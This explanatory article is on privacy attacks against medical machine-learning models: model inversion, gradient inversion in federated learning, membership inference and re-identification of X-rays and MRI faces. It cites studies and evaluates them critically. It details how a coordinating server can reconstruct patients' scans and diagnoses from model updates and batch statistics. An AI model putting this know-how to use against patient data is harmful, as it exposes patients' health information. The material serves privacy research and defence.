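# Privacy risks of model inversion in medical imaging and the Internet of Medical Things

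## What is model inversion, and what leaves the hospital when models are trained jointly?

Model inversion means recovering training data, or features of that data, from a machine-learning model. An attacker can use the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), its outputs, or the model updates that hospitals exchange when they train it together. In medicine, the training data are scans, health records and readings from the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT). The IoMT consists of connected devices that collect or act on health data, such as ECG patches, glucose monitors and smartwatches. Hospitals and device makers exchange models largely to avoid sharing patients' data, but researchers have disagreed since 2014 about how much of that data a model retains.

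### One round of joint training

Suppose three hospitals want a program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Hospital A holds 6,000 labelled images, hospital B 3,000 and hospital C 1,000, but privacy rules prevent them from sharing these images with each other. They can instead use federated learning, in which each site (any participant that holds data) trains the model on its own images and sends only the changes in the model to a coordinating server. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, federated averaging. One round runs as follows.

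1. The server sends the current global model, with parameters W, to every site.
2. Each site trains that model on its own images. The difference between the parameters it ends with and the parameters it received is its model update, ΔW.
3. Each site sends its update to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each site by its share of the images, and adds the average to the global model.

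If site k holds nₖ of the n images, the new global model is

W′ = W + Σₖ (nₖ / n) ΔWₖ

Hospital A therefore counts for 0.6 of the average, B for 0.3 and C for 0.1. If a parameter is 0.50 and training at the three hospitals changes it by +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04 respectively, the weighted average change is 0.060 − 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.058. The parameter becomes 0.558. The server updates every other parameter, often millions of them, in the same way and starts the next round. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

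Each hospital keeps its X-rays but sends the server its model update and its image count, which the server needs to weight the updates. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using the mean and variance of the current batch (the group of examples processed together in one training step) and keeps running averages of both. These averages describe the site's images, and the site sends them with its update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. They assume it can see the models, configuration files, updates and batch normalisation statistics. A participating hospital could attempt something similar with the global model it gets back, but the other sites' changes are already mixed together in it. The finished model may also leave the hospitals,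 through publication or sale, and reach people who had no part in making it.

### Why an update depends on the patients

An update comes from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that show how the parameters should change to reduce the model's error on given training examples.

The simplest possible X-ray classifier makes the link to the patient visible. It has one weight per pixel. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by that pixel's weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that the patient has pneumonia. The radiologist's label y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. Under the usual measure of error, the gradient entry for pixel i is, up to its sign,

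(y − p) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. If the model gives a pneumonia patient a probability of 0.3, every entry is 0.7 times the brightness of the corresponding pixel. The gradient is then the patient's X-ray, dimmed by a constant factor.

Real networks have many layers, and training averages the gradients over a batch of several images, so an attacker can't read an image directly from the update in this way. But the update still depends on the patients' images, so an attacker who has both the model and the update can search for images that would have produced it.

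After a single training step, the update is proportional to the gradient, but hospitals usually take many steps before they send one. With batches of 32, hospital A needs 188 steps to go through its 6,000 images once. Its update therefore adds up 188 gradients, each computed on a slightly different version of the model.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues distinguish a "cross-silo" setting, in which a fairly small number of sites each hold a lot of data and train for many steps, from a "cross-device" setting, in which hundreds or thousands of participants have little data, little computing power and unreliable connections. Networks of wearables are cross-device. A cross-silo update combines data from thousands of patients, but a smartwatch's update may come from one wearer's heart rhythm alone, so anything an attacker recovers from it is that wearer's data.

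Their study, like most work on medical images, concerns sites that hold the same kind of data on different patients. Sites can also hold different data on the same patients, for example when one has the blood results and another has the scans.

### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

Researchers inconsistently use several names for attacks that work backward from a model to data. These attacks are easiest to distinguish by what the attacker starts with and what they obtain.

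| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion of a finished model | The model, or the ability to query it, plus public images or some facts about a patient | A typical image of a class such as "pneumonia", or a missing fact about the patient |
| Gradient inversion | The global model and one site's update from a training round, usually with a prior | Approximate copies of individual training images |
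| Membership inference | One person's record and access to the model | An answer to whether that record was in the training data |
| Re-identification | A scan or recording without a name, plus named data to compare it with | A name |

A prior is what the attacker already knows about how the data look, for example an average chest X-ray. Gradient inversion is a form of model inversion in the broad sense, but it requires access to the training traffic, whereas anyone who obtains the finished model can try to invert it.

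Inverting a finished model usually produces a representative image of a class rather than a specific training image. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the current method in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. The attacker, who has full access to the model, trains an image generator on public pictures of the same general kind and searches it for an image that the model scores highly for the chosen class. The resulting image can expose someone in a face-recognition model, where each class is one person, but a pneumonia class contains many patients, and its representative image need not resemble any of them. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, reserves the term "data reconstruction" for methods that recover specific training examples.

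Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a record the attacker already has; it does not recover an image. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which brought the attack to machine learning, reports more than 70% accuracy on a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records. The result matters when the training set has a sensitive theme. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the examples of mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes, where learning that a person is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

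Most tests of this attack use equal numbers of members and outsiders, which can make it look more accurate than it would be in practice. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) gives the example of an attack that catches every member and wrongly flags 5% of outsiders. Among 2,000 people, half of them members, 95% of those it flags are members. If only 1% are members, the attack flags 20 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about 17% of those flagged are members. An attacker who tests a city's residents against one hospital's model is much closer to the second case.

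Re-identifying the patient is often the last step of an attack, since a reconstructed scan has no name on it. The attacker would have to match it to a named record, such as an earlier scan in a leaked archive.

### The warfarin study

The term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), a study of dosing for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues asked whether someone could run a dosing formula backwards to infer a patient's genes from the dose. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so medical researchers had built formulas that predict a patient's dose from genotype, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. They often published the formulas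 but not the patients' records.

They used records that an international consortium had gathered at 21 sites in nine countries. These were already public, with no names attached, and stood in for private records. The team fitted a linear model to 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for comparison. Their attacker can query the model and knows the target patient's actual stable dose, how common each attribute is among patients, and roughly how large the model's errors are. The attacker also knows either the patient's basic demographics or everything except the genotype.

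The attack lists every combination of the unknown attributes that fits the known facts and runs each one through the model. Each combination x gets a weight, and the score of a genotype g is the sum of the weights of all combinations that contain it:

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × …

Here f(x) is the dose the model predicts, y is the patient's real dose, π is the probability of seeing y when the model predicts f(x), and each p is the frequency of one attribute in the population. The attacker picks the genotype with the highest score. For example, if a patient takes a much smaller dose than people of the same age and build, the attacker infers that the patient has a gene variant that makes the drug act more strongly.

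For VKORC1, which has three possible genotypes, always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than a model built from the same data to predict that gene. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing, which is right 75% of the time. Fredrikson and colleagues also found that the attack was more accurate on the 2,644 patients in the training data than on the 853 outside it, by 3 points for VKORC1 and 1.5 points for CYP2C9. When the researchers re-divided the data 100 times, the attack was still more accurate on the training patients on average.

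### Breach or correlation?

The dispute is over whether to measure the harm by the 22-point gap between the attack and a guess or by the 3-point gap between patients in the data and patients outside it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* already argues for the smaller number. The link between genotype and dose holds for every patient, including those whose data was not used to train the model, and any useful dosing model will reveal it. Francis and Wagner reason that a dataset cannot leak the privacy of a person who is not in it, so they count only how much better an attack does on people in the dataset than on people outside it. They call the remaining 3 points negligible and conclude that the warfarin attack is not a vulnerability at all. Ten privacy researchers, among them Cynthia Dwork of Harvard, made the same argument about US census data in a June 2021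 statement, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that a given smoker has a raised risk, but the studies that established the link did not violate that smoker's privacy.

Two members of the warfarin team, Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later moved partway towards this view. They co-wrote *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which defines an attacker's advantage as success on training patients minus success on the general population. They write that the earlier comparison, with an attacker who has no model, "does not isolate the risk" to people in the training data.

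The case for the larger number depends on what the attacker already knew. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, agree that earlier attacks of this type did little more than infer missing values from population patterns, but point out that this is harmless only if the attacker already had those patterns. They tested this by trying to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital data. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records, 62 of the 100 likeliest candidates were correct without the model and 64 with access to its internals. With only 50 similar records, 24 were correct without the model and 50 with it.

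Both sides have the arithmetic right, but the two numbers matter for different decisions. A patient deciding whether to join the warfarin dataset should consider the 3 points, because staying out would have left the rest of the exposure unchanged. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model should also consider the 22 points, minus whatever an attacker could work out from the medical literature. For warfarin, an attacker could probably work out much of it that way, since the link between VKORC1 and dose was well known by 2014. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), an analysis of data protection law, gives a definition that fits the narrower reading, in which the facts recovered by model inversion are more accurate for people in the training data than for people outside it.

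Terminology is divided in a similar way. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classes the warfarin attack as "attribute inference" because it recovers one unknown fact about a person when the attacker already knows the others. The paper reserves "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct representative samples.

### When the target is an image

Most of this argument does not apply to gradient inversion. General medical knowledge does not include the shape of one patient's ribs, so an attacker who reconstructs a particular X-ray from an update has obtained something that only that patient's data could supply. A baseline is still needed, because an attacker who starts from an average chest X-ray has a plausible image of a chest before using the update.

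Many studies score reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images region by region and equals 1 when they are identical. Chest X-rays look so alike that a blurred, generic chest can score well against almost anyone's scan. A high SSIM therefore does not necessarily mean that the patient is recognisable.

A reconstruction's similarity to the original can be a poor guide to whether it identifies someone, as a study of DNA shows. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, rebuilt short stretches of human DNA from the numerical summaries that laboratories may share in place of the sequence, then tried to pick the right person from a panel of candidates. A stretch that everyone in the panel has in common identifies nobody, even if it is rebuilt perfectly. But for one of the three DNA models they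 tested, an attacker could pick the right person 99% of the time from reconstructions with similarity scores of only 0.51 to 0.56 out of 1, given 256 stretches chosen for their variability and the position of each in the genome.

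## How can a scan be rebuilt from a model update?

An attacker can rebuild a scan by calculation or by search. For some network layers, simple division recovers the layer's input from the gradient. Most image networks do not begin with such a layer, so attackers usually search for an image that would have produced the observed update. Both approaches are easiest to understand in the case where an honest-but-curious server receives one site's update after a single training step, when the update is proportional to the gradient.

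### Exact recovery by division

In the one-layer pneumonia classifier, the gradient was the patient's X-ray dimmed by a constant factor. The attacker doesn't know that factor in advance, but in most networks the update contains it. A fully connected layer consists of neurons that each multiply every input value by a weight, add up the results and add a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

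Let δ stand for how fast the model's error changes as z changes. Raising the bias slightly raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δ. Raising the weight wᵢ slightly raises z by xᵢ times as much, so the gradient for that weight is δ × xᵢ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient leaves the input:

xᵢ = (gradient for wᵢ) / (gradient for b)

The division works whenever δ is not zero. The attacker needs neither the label nor any idea of what the image looks like.

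Suppose patient A's image has four pixels with brightness values (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1), and the bias gradient is −0.5. The weight gradients are then −0.5 times the pixels, and dividing them by −0.5 recovers the image. Now suppose the batch also contains patient B's image, (0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), with a bias gradient of −0.3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
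| Gradient from A | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Gradient from B | −0.18 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Sum | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.8 |
| Sum divided by its bias entry | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | |

The site would send the average instead of the sum, but that halves every entry and leaves the ratios unchanged.

The result, (0.35, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25), is a blend of 62.5% A and 37.5% B, because A contributed 0.5 to the total bias gradient of 0.8. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, for a batch of any size, the division returns Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ, where αⱼ is image j's share of the total bias gradient. Only the third pixel of the result matches the patients' images, because both have the same value there. A blend of chest X-rays would likewise keep what the chests have in common and blur their differences.

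Sometimes the blend contains only one image. Many networks pass each neuron's sum through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An image that gives a neuron a negative sum adds nothing to that neuron's gradient, so if only one image in the batch gives a positive sum, the division returns that image exactly. This happens by chance with an unaltered model, but a malicious server can alter the model to make it happen.

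Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that an attacker can repeat the division layer by layer, back to the original input, if all the layers along the way are fully connected. But image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, using the same few weights at every position. Each weight's gradient therefore sums contributions from the whole image, and division no longer isolates a pixel.

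Many classifiers end with a fully connected layer. Dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives its input, a list of features that the earlier layers computed from the scan. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) work backwards from those features. They pass the gradient back through each convolutional layer and use the gradients of the filter weights as equations for that layer's unknown input. They also extend the method to small batches. Most work on images relies on search instead.

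### Reading the diagnosis

Before searching for the image, the attacker can often read its label, which in medicine may be the diagnosis, from the last layer's gradients. In a standard classifier, the gradient for the score of class n is pₙ − yₙ, where pₙ is the probability the model assigns to that class and yₙ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Only the correct class has a negative value. If the model assigns a pneumonia patient's scan probabilities of 0.3 for "pneumonia" and 0.7 for "normal", the values are −0.7 and +0.7. The signs carry over to the gradients of the last layer's weights, and *iDLG* (2020) uses them to extract the label of a single image.

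*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended the rule to batches by assuming that no two images share a label. That assumption is reasonable for a small batch of photographs in 1,000 categories, but it cannot hold for a pneumonia model with two labels and a batch of more than two patients. The attacker may still learn which diagnoses occur in the batch, but this method doesn't show how many patients have each one.

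### Searching for a matching image

The search is called gradient matching. The attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the image, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

1. Start from a guess, such as random noise or an average chest X-ray.
2. Run the guess through the global model and compute the gradient it would cause.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the observed one.
4. Work out how each pixel should change to reduce the distance, adjust the guess slightly and return to step 2.

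A 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray has 50,176 unknown pixels, while the gradient of ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, has about 11 million entries. The attacker therefore has far more measurements than unknowns. As Geiping and colleagues point out, that does not guarantee a solution, because the gradient depends on the pixels in a complicated way and quite different images can cause nearly the same gradient. Attackers therefore add further terms to the search. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use three parts for chest X-rays, which in simplified notation are

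minimise over x:  D(g(x), g) + a × R_BN(x) + b × R_prior(x)

Here g is the observed gradient, g(x) is the gradient the guess x would produce, and D is the distance between them. R_BN penalises guesses that do not fit the site's batch normalisation statistics, R_prior penalises guesses that look implausible as images, and a and b weight the two penalties.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, using only the first part. Their D was the squared distance ‖g(x) − g‖², and they searched for the image and its label together, starting from random noise. They recovered small pictures of digits, objects and faces almost perfectly, and sentences from a language model nearly word for word. Step 4 requires the derivative of a gradient, and ReLU is poorly suited to this, so they replaced it with a smoother function in the image networks. They also used untrained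 networks and batches of at most eight images.

Geiping and colleagues made the search work on ordinary trained networks. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an image, while its direction carries information about the content. They therefore compared directions only:

D = 1 − (g(x) · g) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g‖)

The cosine distance between two gradients is 0 when they point the same way. The attack also used total variation as a prior, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage speckle. It reconstructed recognisable high-resolution photographs, one at a time, from the gradients of a 152-layer network.

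Tests on small photographs measured pixel accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, with higher values for closer copies. Going back to squared distance lowered the average from 20.1 to 15.1, while removing the total variation penalty lowered it only to 20.0, so this prior contributed very little at this stage.

The results still varied greatly between pictures. The reconstructions revealed much of two photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, but almost nothing of one of a black swan. In a batch of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few were clear. Geiping and colleagues noticed that reconstructions from trained networks drifted towards typical features of the class. For example, one reconstructed owl had larger eyes than the owl in the photograph. If scans behave the same way, a reconstruction from a well-trained pneumonia model may show textbook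 pneumonia in place of some of the patient's own features.

### What batch normalisation reveals

To compute the gradient that a guessed scan would produce, an attacker has to apply the same batch normalisation as the site did, which requires knowing or estimating the batch's mean and variance.

They are also useful as clues to the image. Yin and colleagues added a penalty for guesses whose internal statistics differ from the known ones:

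R_BN(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ²ₗ‖

The sums run over the batch normalisation layers. In layer l, μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the mean and variance that the guess produces, and μₗ and σ²ₗ are the reference values. A guess can match the gradient fairly well and still produce statistics far from the reference values at many layers. Yin and colleagues also ran several searches from different random starts. The searches tended to place the right content in slightly different positions, so they aligned the results and pulled each search towards the average of the aligned results. With these additions, they recovered photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from batches of up to 48.

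Reconstruction quality depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the batch's statistics. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that the code of Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker the private batch's exact mean and variance. When the attacker instead had to estimate these from averages over the whole training set, reconstructions of 16 small images lost detail, and the attack on a single high-resolution photograph produced nothing recognisable.

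Real sites often do send some of this information. After each batch, a site updates its running average with the rule

new average = (1 − ρ) × old average + ρ × batch value

where ρ is usually 0.1. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that earlier attacks failed on chest X-rays when sites updated these averages during training, because the attacks treated the statistics as fixed. They made the search imitate the updates, and it could then reconstruct the X-ray of a site that trained on a single image.

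Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker does not have to settle for the blended average. The server broadcast the old average itself and receives the new one from the site. With ρ = 0.1, rearranging the rule gives

batch mean = 10 × new average − 9 × old average

If the server sent out an average of 2.00 and gets back 2.03, the batch mean was 20.3 − 18.0 = 2.3. The server can recover the variance in the same way, with a small correction for batch size. The result is exact if the site takes one training step and the server knows ρ. After several steps, the new average mixes several batches, so the rearranged rule no longer gives the statistics of any single batch.

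Valadi and colleagues tested the exact statistics on batches of 16 small photographs, using two versions of ResNet-18 that differ in whether normalisation comes before or after each convolution. With normalisation first, the exact statistics raised SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054, and the reconstructions kept some recognisable content. With normalisation second, SSIM rose from 0.013 to 0.041, but the reconstructions showed nothing meaningful. Because these ranges overlap, an SSIM score in this region does not show whether a reconstruction has leaked recognisable content.

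Batch normalisation can also make the attacker's search harder, because the rescaling depends on the images the attacker is trying to find. When Valadi and colleagues had sites train with fixed averages instead, images could be reconstructed from the version of ResNet-18 that had resisted. Sites can also withhold their averages, and *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) notes that not every federated learning system reports them. The attacker must then estimate them from similar public images.

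### Learned priors

Total variation only expresses that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Later attacks use an image generator, a network trained on public pictures, which captures far more about how a particular kind of image looks. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) gives the usual form:

minimise over z:  D(g(G(z)), g) + R(z)

The generator G turns a list of numbers, z, into an image. The attacker searches for the right z instead of the right pixels. This usually leaves far fewer numbers to find, and nearly every candidate looks like an image of the right kind.

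*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that attacks using a trained image generator assume its training images resemble the target images. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that searching a fixed generator returns only images with similar content, not the originals. For a chest X-ray, the result could show another person's chest with the same disease.

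Diffusion models give an attacker more chances to use the gradient to shape the image. Developers train one by adding noise to images in many small steps and teaching a network to undo each step. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and an attacker can use the observed gradient to correct the image along the way. *GUIDE* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to clean up the images that a gradient-matching search produces.

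*GradInvDiff* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) applied gradient-guided diffusion to medical images. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with a diffusion model trained on public images of the same type. Each denoising step has three parts.

1. The diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner picture, m.
2. The attacker adjusts m to reduce the mismatch with the observed gradient, which gives m′.
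3. The attacker blends the two as γm′ + (1 − γ)m and adds random noise only along the direction from m to m′.

The weight γ falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The gradient therefore has the most influence early, while the outline forms, and the diffusion model has more influence over the fine anatomical detail that appears later.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, and on liver CT slices and microscope images of blood cells, both 64 × 64. The table compares it with Geiping and colleagues' 2020 method and with GGDM, a 2024 attack that also uses a diffusion model but applies the gradient with constant strength. Each entry gives SSIM (higher is better), then LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look (lower is better).

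| Images | Attacked network | 2020 method, no learned prior | GGDM | GradInvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | LeNet | 0.784 / 0.583 | 0.791 / 0.445 | 0.716 / 0.164 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-18 | 0.264 / 0.797 | 0.487 / 0.589 | 0.471 / 0.249 |
| Blood cells | LeNet | 0.627 / 0.148 | 0.648 / 0.128 | 0.633 / 0.107 |
| Blood cells | ResNet-18 | 0.449 / 0.315 | 0.539 / 0.238 | 0.578 / 0.185 |
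| Liver CT | LeNet | 0.464 / 0.373 | 0.645 / 0.270 | 0.816 / 0.107 |
| Liver CT | ResNet-18 | 0.382 / 0.655 | 0.426 / 0.599 | 0.711 / 0.298 |

GradInvDiff has the best LPIPS in every row and is far ahead on liver scans. On chest X-rays it trails GGDM on SSIM, and on LeNet even the 2020 method scores higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between looking right and matching the original pixel by pixel. The two are not equally important for judging privacy risk, because an X-ray with sharp ribs in slightly wrong places can look convincing but may not show the patient's ribs.

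LeNet and ResNet-18 are both small networks, and Wang and colleagues told a reviewer they had no room for results on larger ones. Most of the tests also used only one image per batch. On blood cell images, SSIM for ResNet-18 fell from 0.578 with one image per batch to 0.390 with eight.

### Gradient or prior?

To see how much the gradient adds, an evaluator can score the prior by itself. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did this for the X-ray of the site with one image. Their prior, an average of public chest X-rays, already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the patient's scan before the attack began. They define leakage as the relative gain over that baseline:

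(SSIM of reconstruction − SSIM of prior) / SSIM of prior

A reconstruction that scores 0.50 would have a gain of about 35%. But they also report that results around 0.5 were still unrecognisable, so a positive gain does not prove that the patient is exposed. GradInvDiff's 0.471 on ResNet-18 lies between those two numbers, but the comparison is rough because it comes from different X-rays.

The prior still improved the reconstruction in their attack. Without one, the reconstruction lacked "anatomical coherence", and a prior made from retinal photographs gave worse results than one made from chest X-rays.

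Wang and colleagues report no score for their diffusion model without the gradient. In the closest test, on blood cells, they removed the gradient-based adjustment of the image, and SSIM for ResNet-18 fell from 0.578 to 0.321. The gradient clearly contributed there, but the model could still use it to direct the noise, so the test does not measure the prior alone. They did not repeat the test on X-rays. They kept the target images out of the diffusion model's training set, so it could not simply have remembered them.

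Valadi and colleagues ran a more direct test, starting the search from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. If the gradient contains the image, the search should reach it from any start; otherwise, the result should get worse as the noise increases. On small photographs, two of the five networks they tested gave accurate reconstructions from any start, even pure noise. For the other three, the quality of the result depended on the starting point, and much of the improvement over that starting point came from the smoothness penalty, which removes noise from any picture.

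They conclude that the information already in the gradient limits what a prior can add. Nobody has run this test on GradInvDiff. Running it would help settle how much the X-rays in the table reflect real patients.

Researchers can compare a reconstruction with the original scan, but an attacker can't. Diana and colleagues note that attackers can instead inspect reconstructed images by eye. This works when a failed reconstruction is speckled or smeared. But a good diffusion model can produce a convincing chest X-ray even when the gradient provides very little information about the original, so the attacker would need something else, such as an earlier scan of the same patient, to know whether the reconstruction was right.

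## Why are scans and health records more exposed than other data?

Medical data differ from the everyday photographs on which researchers developed most gradient inversion attacks. Scans of the same body part look alike, many sites hold few of them, and developers often shrink them before training, all of which can help an attacker. Other features of medical data make an attack harder. A leak also does more damage when the recovered data identify someone, and many scans can identify the patient even after the hospital has removed the name.

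### What an attacker knows in advance

Chest X-rays show ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places, so the average of many X-rays still looks like a chest, while the average of many everyday photographs is a grey blur. Attackers can build their priors (assumptions about what a scan looks like) from large public collections. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and CheXpert, from Stanford, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients.

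In *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) call simple images such as greyscale X-rays "highly vulnerable" and cite Hatamizadeh and colleagues, but this claim goes further than the cited results. The X-ray that Hatamizadeh's team rebuilt came from a site with only one image, and their prior already resembled it. A strong prior supplies the anatomy that patients share, so it can make a reconstruction look better without revealing more about the patient.

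### Small sites and rare diseases

Developers often train even approved diagnostic algorithms on fewer than 1,000 cases from one centre (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021, *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*). Each patient in a small dataset has more influence on the result. In the earlier example, hospital A needed 188 training steps to go through its 6,000 X-rays once. A clinic with 100 X-rays would need four, and each image would have on average 60 times as much weight in the clinic's update as an image has in hospital A's. The server later gives the clinic's update only a small weight in the global average, but an honest-but-curious server sees the update before averaging.

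Guo and colleagues found that gradient matching works less well with larger batches, more complex networks and better-trained models. Small medical projects are therefore closer to the conditions that favour an attacker, which is why Valadi and colleagues exclude common medical-imaging set-ups from their reassuring conclusions. This applies less to large hospitals, since *Aegis* (2026), which proposes a defence for medical federated learning, reports that attack success falls sharply with large batches, repeated local training and realistic amounts of data.

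Medical labels can also make an attack harder. Guo and colleagues found that reconstruction gets worse when more images in a batch share a label. A pneumonia model has only two labels, so at least 16 images in every batch of 32 have the same one.

A rare disease can put a patient at greater risk. Zheng and colleagues argue that unusual cases may leak more because they change the model more, so patients at the same site may face unequal risks. A rare diagnosis can also identify the patient without any image. If the gradients reveal that a small hospital trained on a case of a very rare condition, a colleague or neighbour may know who the patient was.

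*Federated learning* (Makhlysheva, 2023), a summary for the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, lists small local datasets as an advantage because they interest attackers less than large databases do. This is plausible for thieves who want records in bulk, but less reassuring for a patient whose employer or former partner is looking for that patient's file.

### Shrunken images and large originals

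Guo and colleagues found that resolution affects the attack more than batch size does. The files in ChestX-ray14 are 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so recovering a full-size copy means recovering 21 times as many pixels as in a 224 × 224 version. Three-dimensional scans are even harder to recover. A head MRI of 256 × 256 × 176 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) has about 11.5 million unknown values, roughly the number of entries in the gradient of ResNet-18. Three-dimensional networks have more parameters, but the attacker still lacks the hundreds of gradient entries per unknown value that are available for a small X-ray.

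Developers who shrink X-rays to speed up training make the attacker's search easier. Shrinking also discards detail that could identify the patient, but much of the identifying information survives.

### Matching chest X-rays

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification...*, trained a network to detect whether two chest X-rays show the same person. The network passes both images through identical layers and compares the resulting features. They trained it on 800,000 pairs of images from ChestX-ray14, half of which showed the same patient. On 100,000 new pairs from other patients, it was correct 95.6% of the time.

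When a model judged whether two chest scans came from the same patient, the ribs and the shape of the lungs influenced its decisions most, and new disease between the scans made almost no difference. One version recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart.

Half the test pairs were true matches, which makes the task easier than a real search. An attacker who compared one named X-ray with all 112,120 images in the collection would be looking for three or four true matches. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people, so the search would also return about 2,000 false matches.

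Ranking the images by similarity works better. Packhäuser and colleagues trained another network to do this, and its top-ranked image belonged to the right patient for 99.6% of queries. The figure was 97.6% after they shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels, the size in GradInvDiff's X-ray tests. On two collections the network had not trained on, it was 94.4% for CheXpert and 88.2% for a mixed set of COVID-19 images. The researchers suspect that traces of each hospital's image processing helped on the original collection.

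The attack requires the attacker to already have an X-ray of a known person. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest it could come from a stolen CD, an accidental release by a radiology practice, or a breach at a hospital or insurer.

An X-ray reconstructed from a model update would be harder to match to a patient than the original X-rays used in these tests. A ranking always has a top image, so even if a convincing reconstruction belonged to no patient, the ranking would wrongly link it to someone.

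### Faces in head scans

Head scans are easier to link to a named person because they include the surface of the face, and photographs of named people are much easier to find than their X-rays. For *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers who had recently had a head MRI. They built a three-dimensional face from each scan and used Microsoft's face-recognition software to match the photographs to the faces. Earlier software had matched 27.5% of faces built from CT scans.

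Schwarz's team later repeated the test on 157 people, with and without the face removed from the scan. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) summarises the results. Microsoft has since restricted its service, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues tried free software instead in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025).

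| Test | Scans | People in the test | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues, Microsoft software | Intact MRI | 84 | 83% |
| Follow-up, from Jwa and colleagues | Intact MRI | 157 | 97% |
| Same follow-up | Face removed | 157 | 3–10%, depending on the removal tool |
| Same follow-up | Face removed, then filled in with an average face | 157 | 28–38% |
| Prakaashana and colleagues, free software | Intact MRI | 182 | 58–59% |

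In all of these tests, the right person was among the candidates. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that speakers at the US workshop distinguished finding a known person among a study's scans from matching an unknown scan to one person in the whole population, which is much harder. An attacker with a reconstructed scan and no shortlist faces the harder task.

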